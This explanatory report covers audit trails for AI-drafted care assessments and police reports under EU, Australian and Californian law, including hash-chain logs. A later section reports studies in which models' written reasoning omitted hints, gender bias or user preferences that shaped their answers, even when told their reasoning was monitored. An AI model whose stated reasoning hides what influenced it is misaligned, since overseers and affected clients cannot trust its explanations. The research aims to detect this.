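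*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027. This postpones the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 by 16 months. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a client probably can't rely on it before that date either. The 2024 text set a deadline of August 2030 for systems already in use by public authorities.

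An authority in the EU that uses AI to help decide to cut someone's care in December 2026 therefore has no duty under these articles to keep a log. The GDPR still applies, so the client can ask for a copy of the personal data the authority holds about her, which may include the transcript and the unedited draft if nobody has deleted them.

### Australia after Robodebt

Debate about automated decisions in Australia still centres on Robodebt and its averaging of people's annual income. Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system averaged this income to 500 dollars for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing, and so treated the benefits as overpaid.

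A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023 and found that this use of averaging did not comply with social security law. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek a review and plain explanations on departments' websites, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. It also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, a check that could have quickly exposed the problem in Robodebt.

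Progress has been slow. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten didn't mention the subject. None had published a policy on automated decisions. According to IDM, one agency stated that it never used AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. That statement may have been literally true, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but it would mislead most readers.

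The government did not assign the Attorney-General to develop the legal framework until 2026, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July. A bill on disability support would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

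### A paragraph in the privacy policy

The rule that starts on 10 December 2026 comes from a separate reform of privacy law. It covers federal agencies, private organisations with an annual turnover of more than 3 million Australian dollars, and some smaller businesses such as health service providers. State departments and councils generally come under state law instead.

An organisation has to change its privacy policy if three conditions hold. First, it has "arranged for" a computer program to make a decision alone or to do something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. Second, the decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly. Third, the program uses personal information about that person.

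The policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision-making transparency under the Privacy Act* says the new duty applies to decisions made from 10 December onwards, even if the organisation collected the information earlier. An organisation that ignores the duty may face civil penalties. The policy can leave out commercially confidential information, but Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) notes that this exception doesn't cover facts that would merely embarrass the organisation.

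The rule doesn't require logs, so it sets no retention period for them. An investigator looking into an old decision would have to find the privacy policy in force that day, which may have since been replaced. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) notes that the organisation has no duty to notify the person affected, and that the person gains no right to request information or contest the decision. The same paper reports that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their information. A general statement on a website only partly meets that expectation, because it doesn't tell people that a program helped decide their own case.

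Western Australia has gone further. Since July 2026, state bodies that use automated systems for significant decisions about people must notify those people, explain on request how the system is used, and let them ask for a human to intervene. An older person in Perth may therefore have stronger rights with a state agency than with the federal department that funds aged care.

### When an AI draft is "substantially and directly related" to a decision

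The Australian rule covers a much wider range of software than the EU's. A computer program can be a language model, a set of fixed rules or a spreadsheet, so Idaho's budget tool would clearly count. The rule's limits depend on whether the program is substantially and directly related to the decision. It is substantially related if it is a key factor in helping a person decide.

The OAIC illustrates the difference with a domestic violence crisis line. If a spreadsheet scores callers and staff rely heavily on the scores to decide whom to call back first, the spreadsheet meets the test. If it only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth, it may be directly but not substantially related to the decision.

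Care assessments written with generative AI are harder to classify. In May 2026 the OAIC put an open question to the public about a hypothetical aged care agency whose staff use a chatbot called GPTea. The chatbot summarises applicants' profiles and recommends whether they are eligible, but staff make every final decision. The OAIC published its guidance on 30 September, along with the other material in its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

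According to Piper Alderman, the guidance says that human review doesn't by itself take a decision outside the rule. An organisation should consider how much staff rely on the program's output, how likely they are to override it, whether it is advice or effectively settles the matter, how well they understand it, and how closely the program is built into their work. GPTea would almost certainly be covered under these factors, because its recommendation directly addresses the question staff have to decide and they would need a reason to depart from it.

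It is less clear whether the duty covers a tool that only takes notes. HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that using AI to summarise a document generally does not trigger the duty unless someone uses the summary to make or substantially inform a significant decision. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports the regulator's view that the duty will generally cover generative AI outputs used in significant decisions unless they are "subject to extensive human oversight and control".

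These two positions are compatible, but they make coverage depend on how carefully staff check the drafts, which varied widely in the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews. Under the Australian approach, the rule might cover a note-taker when a hurried worker uses it but not when a careful one does. An agency has one privacy policy for both workers and usually doesn't measure how well either checks. Disclosing the tool would be sensible, and the OAIC recommends caution in doubtful cases.

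The words "arranged for" may leave a gap. The OAIC considers that an employer has arranged for a program if it permits or directs staff to use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments. But if a worker secretly pastes a case into a public chatbot, as the one in Victoria seems to have done, the employer has not arranged for that program, so a client would not learn of its use from the policy.

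### California's law on AI-written police reports

California's law, SB 524, is more specific about records than the other two, but it applies to the police and not to social services. It was signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

It responds to products such as Axon's Draft One. The software takes the audio from an officer's body-worn camera and drafts a report, which the officer reviews and completes, so it is essentially an AI note-taker for the police. SB 524 covers a report that an officer writes with such a tool even if AI produced only part of it. It requires law enforcement agencies to:

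- state on every page that AI helped to write the report, and name the program;
- have the officer who prepared the report sign it, confirming that they have reviewed it and that its facts are correct;
- keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report;
- maintain an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio the report relied on.

Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* emphasises the notice on every page. Prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and anyone else who later reads the report will see it, so unlike the lawyer in Victoria, they do not have to guess from the prose whether AI was used. The law also restricts what suppliers may do with the data they process for the police.

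The duty to keep the first draft is probably the most useful part of California's law for reconstructing how a report was written. If an official report describes a suspect as "lunging" at an officer, a lawyer can check whether that word came from the software. The link to the recording would then help establish whether the suspect lunged. Neither the EU's Act nor the Australian rule expressly requires anyone to keep both the first draft and the official report.

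However, the Legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. An early version, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required the police to keep every draft before the final report. The law as passed covers only the first draft, which a California Legislature analysis defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by AI". This leaves out AI rewrites. If the first draft has "he walked towards me" and the officer asks the software for a more professional version, it might return "he advanced on me". The file would contain only the first draft and the signed report, so the new verb would look like the officer's own choice. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, an AI note-taker similarly added words to a social worker's text.

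### Objections to the California law

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the law. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a press release from the California Senate that police accounts too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. The Assembly passed the law by 50 votes to 17. The California Legislature's *SB 524* records that amendments in the Assembly narrowed the requirements for the audit trail.

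One objection to saving drafts is that it creates extra legal work. Prosecutors may have to hand the drafts to the defence, whose lawyers can then question an officer about every difference from the final report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had deliberately designed Draft One not to store its original drafts, and that an Axon product manager had explained this as a way to spare customers trouble over disclosure. The extra work is a real burden, especially for a small police department, but it arises because the drafts contain information that a defendant may need, which is also a reason to keep them.

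Officers might also find it unfair to have a machine's mistakes held against them. If the software writes that a suspect had a knife and the officer deletes the claim, a lawyer could present the draft as an earlier, contradictory account. SB 524 sensibly prevents this by counting only the signed report as the officer's statement, as LegiList's *SB 524* explains. Social workers would need the same protection if a similar rule applied to them, because a draft with an invented suicide risk could otherwise look like something they once believed.

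The label can be criticized for being the same whether AI wrote almost the entire report or drafted a single paragraph. If most reports carry it, readers will stop noticing it. It may also make them trust a carefully checked report less, as people did in the experiments on disclosing AI use. A label describing what the tool did, such as "drafted from body camera audio", would be more informative, but it would need more effort and leave more room for dispute.

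Another criticism is that the law does too little. The officer's signature confirms a review but doesn't show whether the officer replayed the recording or skimmed the draft for two minutes. The audit trail could help if it recorded the time between opening the draft and signing it, but the law doesn't include times in its list of what the trail must contain.

Because SB 524 covers only police work, it can have odd results. If an officer and a county social worker visit a home together after a report of neglect, and each uses an AI note-taker, the officer's report must carry the notice on every page and the police must keep its first draft. The law puts neither duty on the social worker's agency, although the social worker's note may have more influence on whether the child stays at home.

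### One care assessment under the three laws

An invented case shows these differences in practice. Maria is 74, has Parkinson's disease and receives 20 hours of publicly funded home care a week. In January 2028, after the EU's rules have started to apply, a worker reviews her needs with a tool that records the conversation and drafts the assessment. Maria says she can get out of bed alone on a good day but usually needs someone with her. In the draft, this becomes "gets out of bed independently". The worker corrects a phone number in the draft and signs it. A manager who reads only the assessment cuts her care to 12 hours. In September Maria falls beside her bed, and her son asks for an investigation.

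If Maria lives in Ireland, the investigator must first find out how the supplier classified the tool. If the supplier relied on the exemption for preparatory tasks, the AI Act requires no logs and gives Maria no right to an explanation. The investigator might challenge this classification because the tool wrote the assessment itself and the manager read nothing else, but a successful challenge would not recover records that nobody kept.

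If the supplier accepted that the tool was high-risk, Maria would have been entitled to know about it in January and to ask for an explanation. A good explanation would have told her that the tool drafted the assessment and that the manager cut her hours because the assessment said she could get out of bed independently. She could have corrected this in February, long before the fall. By September, eight months after the visit, the minimum period for keeping the logs has passed. Any remaining logs may show when the tool ran and which version it was, but not what it wrote. The GDPR ruling probably won't help her much, because a manager set the hours.

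If an Australian federal agency ran the service, it should have mentioned the tool in its privacy policy, because the manager relied entirely on the assessment, which made the tool a key factor in the decision. The investigator would find a sentence such as "We use health information and interview recordings in software that helps us decide your level of support." This would prove that the agency uses such software, but not that anyone used it for Maria. The investigator would have to look elsewhere for the draft, perhaps under the rules on public records or through a freedom of information request. If the sentence were missing, the regulator could take action against the agency, but that wouldn't explain the cut.

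California's SB 524 doesn't apply to Maria's assessment, so the investigator would have to rely on whatever records the county had kept for other reasons. The table also shows what would happen if the state extended this police rule to care assessments, since that is the clearest way to compare its records with those under the other two laws.

| What the investigator wants to know | EU, if the tool is high-risk | EU, if the tool is exempt | Australia | California's police rule, if extended to care |
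|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency have to disclose the tool? | Yes, to Maria | Not under the AI Act | Yes, in its privacy policy | Yes, on every page of the assessment |
| Who used it? | Perhaps in the log | No duty to record | No duty to record | Named in the audit trail |
| What did the software write? | Perhaps in the log, if it survives | No duty to keep | No duty to keep | In the first draft |
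| What did Maria say? | No express duty to keep the recording | No duty to keep | No duty to keep | The audit trail identifies the recording |
| Why did the manager cut her hours? | Main elements of the decision, if Maria asks | No duty under the AI Act | No duty under this rule | No duty under this rule |

Under the extended California rule, the investigator could answer most of the questions about the software. The first draft and the signed assessment both contain "gets out of bed independently", so the investigator would know that the tool wrote the phrase and the worker left it unchanged. The manager's reasons would still be missing, but Article 86 would provide them. The two rules would work well together, because a client who learns the reason for a cut can dispute it early, and the draft helps to show where the mistake came from.

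Even then, someone would need to listen to the recording to confirm that Maria had mentioned her bad days. SB 524 requires the police to identify the footage behind a report, but the duty to keep the first draft doesn't cover the footage. If a county copied the rule and deleted its audio after 30 days, its audit trail would point to a missing file.

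## A proposed audit trail for language models, step by step

The European, Australian and Californian rules largely leave the design of an audit trail to suppliers and agencies. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), computer scientists at Brown University, propose a design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. It is meant for any organisation that uses a language model, from a bank to a hospital. One of their two invented scenarios is close to social work. A health system uses a tool called NoteAssist to draft visit summaries, and months later its safety office notices that follow-up of abnormal test results has been late in a cluster of cases. To find out whether the tool contributed, reviewers need to know which version was running, which template it used and how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unchanged. Many organisations either keep such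 facts in supplier documents, configuration files and old emails or don't keep them at all.

### The events it records

The proposed audit trail covers a model's development and use. The developer records where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. An organisation that adopts the model records the exact version and the intended use, then any changes to the model or its templates. At launch it records what went live, where and with which settings. Later entries cover use, faults, incidents and repairs. A council that buys an AI note-taking tool sees only the later stages directly, so the proposal lets a supplier share a signed reference to an entry in its own log, plus a few harmless facts such as a version number, without sharing the rest of the log.

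Software writes most of these entries. People write three kinds: approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control, within limits) and attestations (formal statements, for instance that a test was complete). Each records the person responsible, their reasons or statement, and what it applies to. The human entries go into the same log as the technical ones, with the same identifiers for the model and where it runs, so an investigator can read both in chronological order.

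Suppose Ruth's council had kept such a log. On 12 January the software records a test of version 7 of the home visit template, and on 19 January the head of adult care approves it. On 2 March the software records that version 8, which lacks the old heading for help from relatives, has gone live. The social worker visits Ruth on 12 March. An investigator who filters the log for this tool would see within minutes that nobody approved version 8. The investigator could not see this from a purely technical log, which would leave out approvals, or from a folder of signed approvals, which would leave out the change to version 8.

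The design also allows stricter rules for particular sectors. One rule could require approval before any new version goes live. A rule for human services could require a named worker to sign off on a draft before it enters a client's file.

Australian federal agencies already have similar official advice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for government AI, suggests that logs record who changed a system, under what authority and why. It lets agencies switch the capture of inputs and outputs on or off, so an agency could follow the advice and still have no copy of what the AI wrote. The statement uses "must" for auditability in general, but when the standard came out in July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it.

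### What the researchers built, and what they didn't test

The architecture has three layers. In the first, small pieces of code attached to existing software send an entry whenever a relevant event occurs. The second stores the entries in a log that software can add to but not change without detection. The third lets auditors check that the log is intact, search it and export the entries they need.

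Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small, free Python library to show that this can work. One component attaches to a common tool for training models. Another sits between a web application and the model and logs each request and reply. A third prompts a manager to enter an approval, with its reasons and scope. Everything goes into one text file, with one entry per line.

The researchers published the code and a sample log, but no measurements. They didn't time the software or try it on a real incident, and no auditor, clinician or client used it in a study. Having built it, they claim it takes little effort to add, which is plausible if a programmer does the work. The NoteAssist scenario describes what a log could reveal if every part worked and every organisation took part. They call for studies of how auditors and regulators would use such records.

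A bigger gap for a case like Ruth's is that the prototype doesn't store the summary. For each request, it stores coded fingerprints of the request and the reply, the time the reply took and, optionally, a short preview. An investigator could prove that the tool had produced something on 12 March and check whether a copy from elsewhere was genuine, but couldn't read the summary from the record. The wider design lets entries point to a fuller log with tighter access rules, but the council would have to build that log. It would also need to add a case number, because the standard fields identify the model, the data and the deployment but not the client.

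### How a hash chain exposes a change

The proposal uses a hash chain to make later changes to the log visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, its fingerprint. The prototype uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

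The prototype computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint.

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a simpler rule shows the principle. Each letter has a value, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on. An entry's total is the sum of its letter values plus three times the previous fingerprint, which is 0 for the first entry. The last three digits of that total are the entry's fingerprint.

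| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft opened | 108 | 108 + 3 × 0 = 108 | 108 |
| Medicine corrected | 153 | 153 + 3 × 108 = 477 | 477 |
| Note signed | 112 | 112 + 3 × 477 = 1,543 | 543 |

After Ruth's fall, someone changes the middle entry to "Stairs checked". Its letters add up to 125, so the fingerprint should be 125 + 324 = 449, but the log still has 477. Anyone who repeats the sums will find the mismatch. If the person also replaces 477 with 449, the third entry stops matching, because 112 + 3 × 449 ends in 459 and the log has 543. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later fingerprint.

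Unfortunately, a computer can do that quickly even with SHA-256. Once the culprit has replaced 543 with 459, the whole chain is consistent again, and nobody can detect the change unless somebody else has kept a copy of the number 543.

### What the chain can't detect

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain of this kind on simulated logs of 10,000 entries. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions, and the chain exposed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the fingerprints in batches of 100 exposed that change too. Neither version exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two complete logs and shows different ones to different people. The researchers could detect a fork only by comparing the log with fingerprints they had lodged outside it.

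Replaying the chain alone does not let an auditor confirm that nobody has cut the log short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes the log of a biosecurity tool, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone deletes "Note signed" from the toy log, the first two entries still pass every check. The remedy in *BioFirewall* is to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere outside the operator's control.

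A council could do this by emailing both numbers to its external auditor every night. By October, the auditor would have had the March figures for seven months, so nobody at the council could rewrite Ruth's entries unnoticed. Someone could still rewrite the current day's entries before the email goes out. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded their fingerprints on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap one. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the two sides haven't agreed on a neutral third party. Ruth's family and the council could presumably agree on the auditor.

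Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds of processing and 512 bytes of storage per entry. If a council's staff wrote 3,000 AI-assisted notes a week, with ten entries each, the chain would need less than two seconds of processing and about 15 megabytes of storage a week. The text and audio would take up far more storage.

Two failures matter more in human services than any of these attacks, and fingerprints can't expose either. The first is an event that was never logged. The Victorian child protection worker used ChatGPT through a personal account, so even a perfect chain in the department's own systems would have had no trace of it. To find such gaps, a manager has to compare the log with another record, such as the appointments diary. If a worker made twelve visits and the log shows nine drafts, the manager can ask how the worker wrote up the other three.

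A chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the software at Sharp's clinics added "patient consented" to every note, as the lawsuit alleges, a chain would preserve that sentence unchanged. Storing fingerprints elsewhere doesn't help. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that this method shows a record existed and hasn't changed since. Tamper-evidence should therefore come after the harder job of getting true and complete entries into the log.

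### One AI-drafted note, field by field

The table below sets out a full record for Ruth's March visit. It goes further than the prototype, which was built around models rather than clients.

| Field | Entry for Ruth's note | Software or person? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | Told Ruth at 14:05 that an app would record and draft the notes; she agreed | Person |
| Source material | 52-minute recording and its transcript; no earlier notes | Software, but a person must add what the microphone missed |
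| Prompt and template | Home visit template, version 8, with its hidden instructions in full | Software |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, app version, temperature 0.3 | Software, if the supplier reveals them |
| Output | The whole draft, including "manages stairs; daughter supportive" | Software |
| Edits | Medicine name corrected; line about the dog deleted; no AI rewrites | Software |
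| Checks | Compared the medicine with the box; did not replay the audio | Person |
| Sign-off | Worker's name; draft opened 18:42, note signed 18:46 | Person signs; software adds name and time |
| Reasons for decision | No change to support for now, because her daughter comes twice a week and can help | Person |
| Later use | Assessor opened the note in August and took the mobility answers from it | Software logs the opening; a person must state what they took |

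The software fields would settle who introduced the mistake and let the council search for other clients whose notes came from version 8.

The fields that need a person take staff time, and staff may fill some of them with stock phrases. "Checks" is the most doubtful field, since a worker in a hurry may claim more than they did. The four minutes between opening and signing are a rough test of the claim, because nobody can replay a 52-minute recording in that time. The reasons are more useful than they first appear, because the worker writes them from memory of the visit and may preserve something the draft lost. An assessor in August who read that the daughter "can help" might have thought to ask what she helped with.

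A supplier may also offer to have the software draft the reasons. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives grounds for refusing. The study had models explain unfavourable decisions, then checked the explanations against the factors that had counted for and against each person. Two small models correctly identified whether a factor had counted for or against the person only 71% to 76% of the time. In 86% of these errors, the model presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for turning them down. One of the two, GPT-4o mini, told employees who had outside job offers that they had "had limited external offers". The larger models mostly avoided such mistakes. But even a model that explains a formula perfectly has no access to what Ruth's manager was thinking, and a busy manager may simply accept a plausible reason drafted by the software.

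### Running the same prompt again

If the council had kept the prompt but not the output, running the prompt again usually wouldn't recover the draft, for several reasons.

The first is random choice. A language model builds text in small pieces. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely pieces. Suppose 30% of the drafts the tool writes from Ruth's transcript mention her daughter's help on the stairs. An investigator who runs the tool once in October has a 30% chance of getting a draft that mentions this help, and could then wrongly conclude that the worker had deleted the line.

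Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most likely piece of text every time, but the output often still varies between runs. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this happens because a provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Each sum involves rounding, so the totals may differ slightly. If two words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text after it may change too.

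Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that made all 1,000 texts identical, but it slows processing. *GYROval* reports a loss of capacity of roughly 33%, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a loss of about 61.5% for the basic version. Services that run models for customers don't currently guarantee identical results, so a council can't rely on getting them.

The model may have changed too. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers alter commercial systems without announcing it, and advises researchers to archive the raw outputs. The provider may also have withdrawn the March model by October. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets customers set a seed, a starting number for the random choices, and returns a code that identifies its system's configuration. Both are worth logging,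 although the same seed doesn't guarantee the same text. If the code in October differs from the one in March, the investigator at least knows that the comparison is unreliable.

Finally, the source documents may have changed. Some tools look up a client's earlier notes before drafting. If a colleague later corrected one of those notes, the same prompt would retrieve different material. The log therefore needs a copy of what the model received, or a reference to a version that nobody can overwrite.

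Repeated runs can help identify the cause of an error. If the March model is still available, an investigator could feed it Ruth's transcript 100 times with each template. If the notes left out the daughter's help five times with version 7 and 70 times with version 8, the new template would be the likely cause, and other clients' notes would need checking. These runs would show how the tool tends to behave, but only the saved output shows what the worker had on the screen that evening.

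### What a model's own explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and nearly all will explain an answer on request. Experiments suggest that this stated reasoning often leaves out factors that influenced the output, so a saved copy may not fully show why the model gave that output.

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question, such as that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models that anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the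 reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that saved only the final answers would therefore usually miss these acknowledgements.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reports that two smaller models did much worse, naming the hint in 22.5% and 12% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The paper also reproduces an older example in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had to choose a nurse. Given a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and nothing else changed, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. One argued that someone of 54 would have more experience, which would seem sensible on its own.

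*Walk the Talk?* (2025) found the same omission in a later model, GPT-4o. The model's answers to one question depended heavily on people's gender and social identity, but its explanations did not mention either. A model's explanation of why it wrote a summary would therefore be a poor way to detect the gender bias that the LSE research found.

A model's written reasoning may also be a less complete record when the model searches a client's file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions on which reasonable people disagree, along with clues to the user's views. The clues were either in the user's message or in emails or notes that came through a software tool. For every model, answers that followed the user's views with no recorded decision to do so were more common when the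 clue came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably remove this difference. If a care tool finds a manager's wish to save money in an old email, that wish may well be missing from its written reasoning.

An investigator may not be able to see the full reasoning. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a largely automated test of thirty models, reports that the newer commercial ones, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, show users only a summary of it. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. The results also depended on which AI model judged the transcripts, so the exact percentages in all these studies deserve some caution.

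A model's failure to mention an influence can be weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an old email influenced a recommendation. Suppose also that the model would mention a real influence 40% of the time, and would wrongly mention one 2% of the time. If the reasoning mentions the email, the chance rises to about 95%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 38%. If the model instead mentioned 90% of real influences, an omission would lower the chance to about 9%, but investigators rarely know how often their model mentions real influences.

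In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute others' interpretation of the hint tests. They argue that a short explanation must leave things out, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest is untrue. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied other tests, such as whether removing a step from the model's memory changed the answer. In some models, more than half of this reasoning passed. They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly to see whether the hint would eventually be mentioned. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the others stayed below 50%. With less obvious hints, the extra attempts made little difference.

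The test of thirty models offers some support for their view. Every model was more likely to mention and use a hint that pointed to a wrong answer than one that pointed to a right answer. Investigations usually start because something went wrong, so the models' reasoning may be most informative in the cases that get investigated. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and the result may not hold for a task as different as a care assessment.

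An investigator can use a model's stated reasoning as a lead, but not as proof that nothing else played a part. If the reasoning behind a recommended care budget includes "daughter provides daily care", the investigator can check that against the transcript and may find an error in minutes. For a tool that scores or recommends, the reasoning is worth saving, labelled as written by the model. For a note-taking tool it adds little, because a reader can compare the draft with the transcript. Bindschaedler and colleagues left it out of their log, partly because it can contain private material and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it.

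Changing the input is a better way to find out what caused an output than asking the model. An investigator could run Ruth's transcript many times unchanged and many times with a man's name and pronouns, as the nurse experiment did, and compare the drafts. Luo and colleagues use a related idea to make explanations more reliable. Their software removes every fact that the explanation didn't credit, then runs the question again. This made explanations match the actual influences much more closely. But in a care decision, if the explanation left out the daughter, the software would delete her from the case, and the second answer would be wrong even though it was consistent with its explanation.

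### Who can open the log, and how to delete from it

A full record of Ruth's visit would be one of the most sensitive files the council holds. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping personal content to a minimum and preferring facts such as times and version numbers to raw text. That is sound advice for most of the log, but Ruth's case depends on a single clause of raw text. Their prototype doesn't resolve this conflict, because they left confidentiality out of its scope, and anyone who could open the file could read it.

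The better solution is to store the two kinds of material separately, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do. Their chain holds only fingerprints and basic facts such as the time and the tool, while the content is encrypted elsewhere, with a different key for each item. An auditor who needs three items out of a thousand gets three keys and can't derive the others from them. However, the software derives all the keys in a batch from one shared key, so anyone who obtains that key can open the whole batch. The basic facts also need care, because an entry showing that a worker used a domestic violence template at a particular address reveals a good deal even without the content.

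Access should depend on need. The worker needs the draft until sign-off. After that, only someone answering a complaint, a legal claim or a request from the client would normally need to open the drafts and transcripts, and the log should record each time they do. The person who runs the note-taker shouldn't also control the log. Staff also need protection, as Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs shouldn't become an excuse for watching workers. A manager could easily rank staff by the minutes between opening and signing a draft. Workers might then leave drafts open to look careful, which would make the figure unreliable as evidence.

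The council can delete a transcript and still verify the whole hash chain if the chain stores the transcript's fingerprint rather than the transcript itself. If the middle entry of the toy log contained Ruth's words and the council erased them, nobody could recalculate 477, and a lawful deletion would look like tampering. When the retention period ends, the council deletes the transcript and adds a new entry recording when it did so and under which rule.

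This can fail in two ways. First, destroying an item's own key isn't enough in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, because the software can derive it again from the batch key. The council would have to destroy or replace the batch key too, after giving the other items in the batch new protection. Second, a fingerprint can reveal a short text. If a field for suicidal thoughts can only contain "yes" or "no", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before fingerprinting it prevents this, provided the council later deletes the number along with the text. Even then, Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. That depends partly on whether someone could still link the remaining entries to a person.

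Once the transcript is deleted, its fingerprint can confirm that another copy is genuine, but it can't recover what Ruth said. The council therefore has good reason to send Ruth the transcript as well as the note before deleting its own copy. If her daughter still had that file in October, the council could check it against the March fingerprint, and neither side could accuse the other of rewriting the conversation. The daughter would need the original file, because a version retyped or saved in another format would have a different fingerprint.

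## How much recording workers can bear: England's Integrated Children's System and the AI time savings

A person has to fill in about half the fields in a full record of Ruth's visit. England has already asked child protection workers to do a lot of structured recording. In the 2000s, the government made councils use the Integrated Children's System (ICS), an electronic case record with standard forms and deadlines. It was partly meant to give managers and inspectors a permanent record of what staff did for each child.

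### A ten-page form for every child

There were good reasons to want such a system. Eight-year-old Victoria Climbié died in London in 2000 after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Lord Laming's public inquiry heavily criticised how social services had handled referrals and assessments. A family friend had contacted social services twice about Victoria and asked to stay anonymous. Staff in two London boroughs tended to assume that anonymous callers were malicious. If workers have to record why they dismissed a call, a manager can at least question their reasons.

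Assessments had also been taking too long. Munro became the system's best-known critic through *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, which the government commissioned in 2010. But she accepted that the deadlines addressed a legitimate concern about cases drifting, and that there had been "no golden age" before the reforms.

Under the new rules, a team had one day to decide how to respond to a referral. If it chose an initial assessment, a worker had seven days to see the child and complete the form. *The Chiasmus of Design*, by Wastell, White and Broadhurst, reports that the form was typically ten pages long, with well over twenty free-text boxes on subjects such as the child's "self-care skills". Every child in a family needed a separate record. The software reminded workers of their deadlines, and one council used traffic lights to show the time left.

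The government commissioned the University of York to evaluate the system in four pilot councils in England and Wales. The researchers finished in May 2007, but the government had still not published their report in April 2008, when Digital Health's *Integrated children's system failed to prove itself* (2008) revealed that the report raised "serious reservations" about the system's design and use.

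In Community Care, the York team said that most social workers liked the idea of electronic records, which were easier to read and more secure. But recording took longer than before. In 72 completed cases, social workers spent an estimated 2.5 hours on recording for an initial assessment and 8.5 hours for a core assessment, which is more detailed. English councils carried out about 390,600 initial and 141,500 core assessments in 2009–10, according to provisional figures in Munro's first report. If the York averages applied nationally, recording these assessments would have taken about 2.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,360 people. This is a rough estimate, because the averages came from pilot councils several years earlier.

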